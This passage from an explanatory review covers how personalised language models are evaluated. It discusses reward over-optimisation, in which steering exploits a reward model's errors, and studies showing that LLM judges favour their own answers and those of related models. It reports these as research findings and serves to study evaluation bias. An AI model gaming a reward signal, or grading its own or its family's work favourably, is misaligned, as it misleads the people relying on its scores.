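The pick loses only if the ordinary draft scores highest of all 17, so its expected win rate is 16/17, or 94%. This would be true even if the reward model had learned nothing about Ben and gave each text an arbitrary fixed number. A high score shows that steering moved the output towards what the reward model scores highly, but not that Ben would like the answer. A low score is more informative, because it means that the steering failed even by the reward model's scores.

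Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used this kind of evaluation for the decoding method that Rezk and colleagues later tested. Steering raised the average reward by 19.56%, as scored by the same reward model that did the steering. The percentage is also hard to interpret because reward scores have no fixed zero. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 graded answers to 300 prompts, and the steered answer won or tied in 64.33% of comparisons.

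### What happens when steering goes too far

Circular evaluation can do harm because a reward model's score and the user's opinion don't always rise together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed how they diverge. Human verdicts were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices, used them to steer a language model, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

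At first, both scores rose. With more steering, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell, which is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of steering by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the steered model's answers have moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score rose above its starting point by:

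best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α reflects the early benefit of steering, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. In best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a d of about 1.4, and the best of 1,000 about 2.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

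Part of the explanation is that selecting the highest score also selects for errors in an answer's favour. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is error. That would slow the improvement but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues infer that there is also another cause. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models one possibility, in which the reward is partly true acceptability and partly a spurious feature that happened to correlate with it in the training data. Under strong steering, the spurious part can dominate, so Ben's reward model might at first select answers with a useful formula but eventually select answers full of irrelevant ones.

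*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

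√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K is well above log M, more steering brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this ceiling very slowly, because it grows with √log M, which is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which was itself a reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. For their smallest proxy, the √log M formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the square root.

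These results matter for personalisation because one person supplies so little data. Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A Pref-LaMP user has about 49, so personalised methods also draw on other users' choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that rewards learned from such narrow feedback may be especially easy to exploit. That is plausible, but Gao's and Aouad's experiments didn't test it, because their reward models weren't personalised.

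### Four ways to represent a user

Rezk and colleagues compared several personalised reward models. Besides LoRe, they included PReF, from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; PAL, from Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*; and VPL, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Each represents a user by a vector:

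| Method | The user's vector | Score for answer y to prompt x |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Weights w, none negative, adding up to 1 | w · R(x, y), where R is a set of shared reward functions |
| PReF | Coefficients λ, positive or negative | λ · φ(x, y), where φ is a set of shared reward functions |
| PAL | An ideal point, made by mixing shared prototypes | Higher the closer the answer is to the ideal point |
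| VPL | A vector z, which an encoder infers from a few of the user's choices | r(x, y, z) |

The form of the vector affects which tastes a method can easily express. PReF can give Ben a negative coefficient for plainness, so plain wording lowers an answer's score. PAL suits someone who wants a medium-length answer and dislikes both extremes. PReF also shows each new user the pairs whose outcomes it predicts with the least confidence. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 such pairs were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

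### Steering one word at a time

Rezk and colleagues steered the language model with Khanov and colleagues' version of reward-guided decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the method takes the k most likely next tokens and scores each candidate v:

score(v) = language model's score for v + w × reward(text so far, followed by v)

It adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats the process. The weight w sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the answer to Ben so far is "You can work out the payment with a":

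| Next word | Language model's score | Reward | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calculator | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| formula | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The model writes "calculator" with weak steering and "formula" with strong steering. Too much steering can lower even the reward model's score. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, the average reward rose with the steering weight w up to a point and then fell, perhaps because the best next word doesn't always lead to the best answer.

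A further difficulty is that the reward model has to score half a sentence, although it learned from complete answers. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, address this with a reward model that scores every token. It works like a small language model, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. During decoding, the chance of each next token is proportional to:

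P(v) from the language model × P(v) from the reward model, raised to the power 1/β

A smaller β means stronger steering. Rezk and colleagues include GenARM as a baseline, along with a general reward model that ignores the user.

### Titles that the users wrote

In Pref-LaMP, each user is a researcher. The language model reads the abstract of one of the researcher's papers and writes a title, which the benchmark compares with the paper's actual title. Rezk and colleagues took the papers from LaMP, an earlier personalisation benchmark. They trained the reward models on 485 users and tested them on another 126.

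To train a reward model and measure its ranking accuracy, they also needed a rejected title for each abstract. They first had a language model write these titles, but a simple classifier could tell them from the real ones by signs of machine writing. They then switched to using the title of a paper by other researchers with a similar abstract.

The main measure of quality is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that two texts share. If the researcher wrote "How Borrowers Choose a Mortgage" and the model wrote "Why Borrowers Choose a Mortgage", four of the five words match and the score is 80 out of 100. The calculation doesn't use a reward model, so steering can't raise the score just by exploiting the reward model's errors.

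### Results with the largest language model

The reward models had half a billion parameters, and the language models that wrote the titles had between half a billion and seven billion. The table shows results for the largest language model. "Decoding accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the full decoding score, including the language model's part, is higher for the user's title than for the rejected one. For the win rate, each reward model compared the titles it had steered with unsteered ones.

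| Method | Ranking accuracy | Decoding accuracy | Win rate by its own reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 45.96 |
| General reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.91 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 99.8% | 45.17 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 45.97 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 55.5% | 45.82 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 48.4% | 37.57 |
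| No steering | – | – | – | 45.46 |
| Random examples of the user's titles | – | – | – | 47.42 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's titles | – | – | – | 48.90 |

PAL ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, but it has no other results because Rezk and colleagues couldn't use it for decoding. The table also omits P-DPO, which trains the language model itself, because its reported figures are identical for all four model sizes.

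GenARM is the clearest example of how circular evaluation can hide a lack of improvement. Its own reward model scored it above the unsteered model 99.8% of the time, yet its titles were no closer to the researchers' own. Its ROUGE-1 score was 0.29 lower than the unsteered model's, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The general reward model ranked 85.0% of pairs correctly and LoRe ranked 65.6% correctly, but their ROUGE-1 scores were nearly the same. Putting examples of the user's abstracts and titles in the prompt, without a reward model, gave the best results. Examples retrieved from papers similar to the new one raised the score by 3.4 points over the unsteered model, and random examples raised it by 2.0. This method worked only with the larger language models. At half a billion parameters, retrieved examples slightly lowered the score, and reward-guided decoding did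 better.

Rezk and colleagues then checked whether any of the usual measures predicted ROUGE-1. Kendall's correlation is the share of method pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Size of language model | Ranking accuracy | Decoding accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.126 | −0.017 | −0.135 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.126 | −0.054 | −0.188 |
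| 3 billion | −0.148 | −0.158 | −0.112 |
| 7 billion | −0.114 | −0.112 | −0.034 |

All the correlations are negative but close to zero. Rezk and colleagues call this the "complete failure of standard evaluation". That goes too far, because only nine steered methods had results for all three measures. With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Some methods were also unstable. VPL's ROUGE-1 score has a reported spread of 14 points between runs. If there were three runs, the figures would fit two ordinary runs near 46 and one that collapsed.

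### How much the rewards changed

The correlations may also be weak because the rewards had little effect on the wording. With the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, three reward models with ranking accuracies of 65.6%, 67.3% and 85.0% all had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.47. Their scores on two other measures of similarity, one of them based on meaning, matched to within 0.01. Reward models that often changed the wording would be unlikely to agree so closely. The rewards probably seldom changed which word came next, so the three methods produced nearly the same titles.

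If so, their shared lead of 1.6 points over the unsteered model came from some other difference between the two set-ups. The win rates would look even worse, because the general reward model's 99.9% and LoRe's 73.7% would be scores for almost identical titles. But the case against ranking accuracy would also be weaker, because the output can't show whether a reward model is accurate if the reward model hardly affects it. Repeating the test with several values of w would settle this.

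The two methods that work token by token evidently changed more. GenARM made little difference to the overlap, while the general reward model averaged over tokens lowered it by 6.5 points, even though it had the highest decoding accuracy in the table. One possible reason is over-optimisation. Another, suggested by Rezk and colleagues, is that a single badly scored token can send the rest of the text off course, even if the scores are right on average.

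### What titles can't show

Rezk and colleagues took each rejected title from another paper, so a judge can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher. This would explain why a reward model that ignores the user came top. Its 20-point lead over LoRe in ranking accuracy may therefore mostly reflect skill at matching titles to abstracts, which is of little use to a language model that already writes titles that fit.

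PReF's low accuracy may also be due more to the data than to the method. PReF needs many users to have judged the same pairs, but researchers in Pref-LaMP mostly have their own papers. Rezk and colleagues also had to modify PReF, because the original scores pairs of answers and decoding requires a score for a single text.

A title is a narrow test of personal taste because it is only a few words long, its content depends mainly on the paper, and co-authors may have helped to write it. Word overlap also doesn't measure satisfaction. The researcher might prefer "What Home Buyers Want From Lenders" to "How Borrowers Choose a Mortgage", though the two titles share no words.

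This measure also favours retrieved examples. Researchers often write several papers on one subject, so the title of a similar paper is likely to contain some of the right words, whatever the researcher's style. Examples can also teach the model what titles of research papers look like. Giving it another researcher's titles on the same subject would show how much of the 3.4-point gain comes from personalisation. The ranking of the methods changed between models with half a billion and seven billion parameters, so it could change again with today's much larger models.

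### Two opposite conclusions about ranking accuracy

Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy is useless for choosing a reward model, while Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor. The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Pref-LaMP | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a title for an abstract | Answer a personal question |
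| Standard of quality | Word overlap with the user's own title | A language model's grades against the asker's rubric |
| Steering | Scores for each next token | Best-of-16 selection, and PPO training |
| Reward models | Nine, both personalised and general | Six, all general |
| Language model | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |

The two papers' measured results differ much less than their conclusions. Kendall's rank correlation is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO in Ma and colleagues' rankings, compared with about −0.1 in Pref-LaMP. With so few reward models, these differences could easily be due to chance.

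There are still two reasons to expect ranking accuracy to matter more in Ma and colleagues' set-up. First, in best-of-16 selection and PPO, the reward model scores complete answers, as it does in the ranking test, whereas in reward-guided decoding it has to score unfinished ones. Some ranking skill seems to be lost in decoding, since Rezk and colleagues found only a weak link between ranking accuracy and decoding accuracy on two other datasets, with Kendall correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Second, Ma and colleagues use the same rubrics for the ranking test and the grading, whereas in Pref-LaMP the ranking test mostly rewards a match with the abstract and ROUGE-1 rewards the author's exact words.

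Neither study asked users what they thought of the steered text. Shenfeld and colleagues did, in a small study where 28 volunteers each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned their preferences from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer, who didn't know the test had changed. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. They made these judgements themselves, without the reward model. But they never compared their adapted answers with ones adapted to somebody else, so some of the adapted answers may have won because they appealed to people in general.

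## Whether judges favour answers from their own model family

A judge that had no part in steering the answers can avoid circular evaluation, but it may still belong to the same family as the model that wrote them. In Ma and colleagues' steering test, for example, Qwen2.5-32B graded the answers of a smaller Qwen model. Family preference is like self-preference, except that the judge favours answers from other models in its family. The main experiments on both biases use unpersonalised answers, but their judges are the same kind of general language model that grades personalised ones.

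### Splitting a score into its parts

A high score for a relative's answer is not enough to show favouritism, because the answer may be good or the judge may be generous to everyone. A simple model separates these possibilities:

score = answer quality + judge's leniency + self term + family term + noise

The self term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when another model from the judge's family did. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to estimate a statistical model of this kind, with human ratings as the measure of quality.

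Suppose a personalised system runs on a Qwen model and its baseline runs on a Llama model. Three judges, none of which wrote either answer, give average scores out of 10:

| Judge | Personalised system (Qwen) | Baseline (Llama) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen model | 7.6 | 6.5 | +1.1 |
| Another Llama model | 6.5 | 6.6 | −0.1 |
| A Gemma model | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

If the Gemma judge favours neither family and the noise averages out, the real difference in quality is 0.5. The Qwen judge adds a family term of 0.6 to the personalised system's score, and the Llama judge adds 0.6 to the baseline's. The Gemma judge is the strictest, but that doesn't affect the gap between its scores for the two systems, because it is equally strict with both. A researcher who used only the Qwen judge would report more than twice the real lead and couldn't detect the error from that judge's scores.

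Leniency matters when different judges score the same answer. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models judge whether each reply dealt appropriately with the missing text. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also more lenient with the other models' replies, and allowing for this reduced the 16-point difference to 11. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, and third, close to the bottom, when its verdicts were excluded. The study had only one model from each company, so the 11 points could be self-preference, family preference or both. With so few conversations, they could also be chance.

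### A crossed experiment with four families

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 9,312 verdicts in all. When a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the pair counted as a tie.

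For each family, the table shows the average share of its comparisons that it won, with a tie counting as half a win. The lifts are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family | According to its own judge | According to the other three judges | Lift | Own judge's average for the other families | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 48.6% | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 46.0% | 16.0 |
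| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.6% | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 50.1% | −0.4 |

The lift compares how different judges treat the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. The average lift was 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. The raw gap compares how one judge treats different families, so it also depends on the quality of their answers. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's were the weakest.

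The other three judges aren't neutral, because each also favours its own family when that family is the opponent. If all four judges favour their own families equally, a lift of 6.7 points means that a same-family judge adds about 5 points compared with a judge related to neither system.

Awuni and colleagues state that no judge graded its own answers, so the lift should reflect only family preference. However, a larger and a smaller model from each family judged the same answers in separate runs, so if either model wrote its family's answers, one run included self-judgement. The lift was 6.7 points with the larger judges and between 4.6 and 6.6 with the smaller ones, so self-judgement is unlikely to explain all of it.

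The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The effect was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Counting these pairs as ties removes the effect of order, but it also hides any family preference in them.

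### Differences between judges and tasks

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade the answers, which human annotators also rated. GPT and Claude judges gave other models in their own family higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The self-preference was small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only about the same size.

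The absence of family preference in Llama judges seems to conflict with the crossed experiment, although Llama had the smallest lift there too. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different kinds of grading. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that the task also matters. In that study, judges graded answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. The study measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for related models by the rate for unrelated ones. A ratio of 1 means no family preference.

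| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The Llama and Claude judges both favoured models from their own families on code but were harder on them than on other models in medical conversations. A family preference measured on one task may therefore not hold on another. Three of the five ratios for following instructions are too close to 1 to establish any preference.

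Judges showed self-preference even when the criteria were precise enough for a program to check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria, which is a concern for personalisation studies that report win rates.

### Whether the family's answers are simply better

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, rather than out of bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while a panel of three models from other developers preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%.

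Comparing how different judges rank the same answer addresses much of this objection. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked each set of eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen3.8 27B ranked its own answer above just 18.8% of the others, but still 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places.

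The eight models came in pairs from four families. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate family preference. But their two averages together allow an estimate. Let s be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and f the same figure for its sibling's answer. The "other seven judges" in the first average include the sibling, so:

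s − f/7 = 1.22

(s + f)/2 = 1.27

These give s ≈ 1.4 and f ≈ 1.2 if both averages weight the eight models equally. The judges apparently favoured their siblings' answers almost as much as their own.

Even when all the judges grade the same answer, the judge that wrote it could be right and the others wrong, perhaps because it has relevant information that they lack. Human judgements offer some evidence against this explanation. In the crossed experiment, two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and Awuni and colleagues added the annotators' verdicts to a regression predicting the judges' choices. If quality explained the family preference, the coefficient for that preference should have fallen, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. However, the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their verdicts could miss small differences in quality. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the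 answers in Ansari and colleagues' study.

Code provides a firmer test, because running it shows whether the judge's verdict is correct. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of 20. Some of this gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, so quality and difficulty explain only part of the apparent bias. On medical conversations, Qwen3 235B's self-preference disappeared when it was compared with models of similar quality.

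### Names, familiar text and style

Hiding the writers' names did not stop Ansari and colleagues' judges from favouring their own answers. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges must therefore have been responding mainly to something in the answers.

Judges may favour their own family's answers because the writing is familiar, meaning that they assign it a relatively high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) found that most of the judges tested preferred predictable text more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them, and would also tend to favour those of related models, which often write alike. But most of these judges were early models,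 and the researchers couldn't obtain probabilities from GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference.

The crossed experiment supports part of this explanation. Judges gave each token in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. A judge from the same family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before Awuni and colleagues added the difference in likelihood between the two answers to the regression, and by 12% afterwards. The regression coefficient, which is in log-odds, fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

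That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training data, for instance, could make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Adding a variable to this type of regression can also change the other coefficients, even if that variable isn't part of the cause. A better experiment would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

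Predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' newer judges. On code, self-preference persisted even among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, with a ratio of 1.48. Recognition seemed to matter more. The ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified code as their own and 0.72 when they didn't. On the other two tasks, the judges in this analysis had little self-preference on average.

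Style probably contributes too. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite two systems' answers in the same lively style. Before the rewrite, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answers by 18.7 points more than the outside panel did. Afterwards, the gap fell to 7.2 points. Rewriting could be a useful check in ordinary evaluations, but it is risky for personalised answers because the user may have asked for the original style.

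### Models trained on the judge's answers

Judges can also favour models from other families that were trained on the judges' answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on each set of answers. The three original models judged the trained copies against each other.

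The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. It also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

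| Relation of the judges to the models that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and higher on subjective ones, such as writing. This suggests that personalised answers may be especially prone to leakage, since they involve matters of taste.

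The score depended heavily on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student was trained on answers the larger models wrote, 5.2% when it was trained on their choices between answers, and −2.7% when it had no training but saw a few of their answers as examples in the prompt. A personalised system that only puts a user's profile in the prompt therefore seems less risky than one fine-tuned on synthetic answers.

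P-GenRM's training is closest to the 5.2% case. OpenAI's o3 wrote evaluations that were used to train the reward model, and the reward model's scores were then used to train a Llama model. GPT-4o was one of the graders. Any leakage came through the scores rather than copied answers, so it was probably modest.

### When the bias cancels in a test of personalisation

The gap between the judge's scores for a personalised system and its baseline is the difference in quality plus any difference in the judge's favouritism. When the same model writes both answers, the judge's bias towards itself or its family affects both scores roughly equally and cancels out, as it mostly did in Personalized RewardBench, but the bias remains in the gap when the two systems come from different families and the judge is related to one of them.

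| Personalised system | Baseline | Judge | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the user's profile | Same Qwen without the profile | Qwen | Mostly cancels |
| Qwen | Llama | Another Qwen model | Favours the personalised system |
| Qwen | Llama | Another Llama model | Favours the baseline |
| Qwen | Llama | Gemma | No direct family effect |
| Llama trained on GPT-4o's answers | Original Llama | GPT-4o | May favour the personalised system through leakage |

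In the second and third rows, a bias of 5 points, as estimated in the crossed experiment, would give the personalised system a win rate of about 55% or 45% when the two systems are equally good. Changing the judge could therefore move the result by 10 points without any change in the answers.

Cancellation in the first row is only approximate, because personalisation changes the text. If Ben's profile leads Qwen to write an answer full of formulas, a Qwen judge that hasn't seen the profile may favour the plain baseline because it is more familiar, while one that has seen the profile may favour the personalised answer because the formulas are more predictable. None of these experiments measured either effect. Using the same model for both answers also doesn't stop a judge from rewarding explicit mentions of the user.

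When the systems must come from different families, the simplest choice is a judge unrelated to both. Another option is to average the scores of judges from the two families. In the example with scores out of 10, the Qwen and Llama judges' gaps of 1.1 and −0.1 average to 0.5, the real difference. The average is exact only if both judges favour their own family equally, but the lifts in the crossed experiment ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

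Larger panels reduce the bias but don't remove it. On code, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to 4.2. The judges sometimes marked the same failed tests as passed, and voting can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

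## Models that reward the personalisation they write: a comparison with human ratings

A judge from another model family may still misunderstand the user in the same way as the model that wrote the answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five models both write and judge personalised answers, and compared the models' verdicts with those of three human annotators. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three openly available models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B).

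### Real users and facts about them

The study draws on 550 conversations by 50 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The annotators' labels cover 47 of these users. WildChat identifies users only by internet address, so some "users" may be several people.

Llama 3.3 extracted lasting facts about each user from their conversations, such as that the user is a Java developer. The annotators, recruited through Prolific, then checked these facts against the conversations. They doubted or rejected far more of the facts about real users than of those about simulated users. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had turned a single event into a lasting trait, for example by recording that someone was learning French because they once asked for a translation. In another 16%, it mistook the content of a task for information about the user, such as the work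 experience in a fictional cover letter.

### Which facts should affect an answer

Zhang, Liu and August paired the users' facts with 41 new prompts. For each of 3,969 pairs, the annotators and the five models decided whether the fact should influence the answer. The table shows their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Who is compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.60 |
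| Two annotators | 0.43 |
| A model and an annotator | 0.30 |

The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did, but they used a much lower threshold for relevance. Annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant, and models 40% to 60%. This difference alone limits agreement between models and annotators. If an annotator marks 20% of the facts as relevant and a model marks 50%, kappa can't exceed 0.40, even if the model picks every fact that the annotator picked. The models found most of the facts that a majority of annotators chose (82% to 98%), but the majority had rejected more than 60% of the models' picks.

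The instructions may have encouraged this, because they were to answer yes if the fact would change the answer in any way, including its tone or examples, and the models may have applied them more literally than people did. For instance, a small Qwen3 model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After training on the annotators' majority verdicts, it left that fact out, and the share of its picks that matched the majority rose from 27% to 61%.

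The figure for human agreement might also be higher than a random group of people would produce, because Zhang, Liu and August chose these three annotators from a pilot in which their pairwise kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. According to a caption, the annotators' screen showed the models' votes, which could have pulled their answers towards the models'.

### Ratings of the finished answers

For the final test, the five models received only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators and the models then compared each personalised answer with a generic one, in random order. For each fact, they gave a rating from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). The 80 comparisons produced 367 ratings from each annotator.

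| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, slightly above the neutral point of 3, so personalisation helped a little overall. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude averaged just above 3, and those by Qwen and Gemma averaged below it. These differences are rough because there were only 80 comparisons across five writers.

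All five judges rated personalisation more highly than the annotators did. A judge that does this can still rank answers well, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change the correlation. Llama gave by far the highest ratings, yet they also had the highest correlation with the annotators' ratings. Of the openly available judges, only Qwen and Gemma had very low correlations, although the paper's text describes the whole group that way.

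### Whether a correlation of 0.38 is low

Zhang, Liu and August conclude that the judges are unreliable substitutes for people. But the annotators agreed only weakly among themselves, with an average correlation of 0.325 between any two of them. Comparing this directly with Llama's 0.376 would flatter the judge, because the average of three people's ratings is steadier than one person's and so easier to predict. If a fourth annotator agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other, the fourth annotator's correlation with their average would be about:

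3 × 0.325 / √(3 + 6 × 0.325) = 0.44

The best judge, at 0.38, was therefore only slightly worse than another human annotator would probably have been. A judge that perfectly captured what the annotators had in common could reach about 0.77, so there is room for improvement. Small reward models that the researchers trained on the human ratings did no better, at around 0.3.

The annotators were also strangers to the users, and Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. The 54.6% figure therefore reflects other people's judgements, and the users themselves might have given a higher or lower one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead recruited people with profiles drawn from their own chats with an assistant, but it warns that preferences learned across many participants may still not match what one user expects.

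Other studies report much closer agreement between judges and annotators. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of comparisons (kappa 0.80). In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.87 on answers that might be over-personalised. But in the first study the annotators picked the answer that was "more personalized and useful", and in the second they followed the same guidelines as the judge. Judges may be better at recognising personalisation than at telling whether it improved the answer.

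### Mentioning the user

Judges may give generous ratings because they reward visible signs of personalisation. An answer might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue as it would for anyone else. Zhang, Liu and August had GPT-5.4 identify answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, and compared their ratings with those of the other answers.

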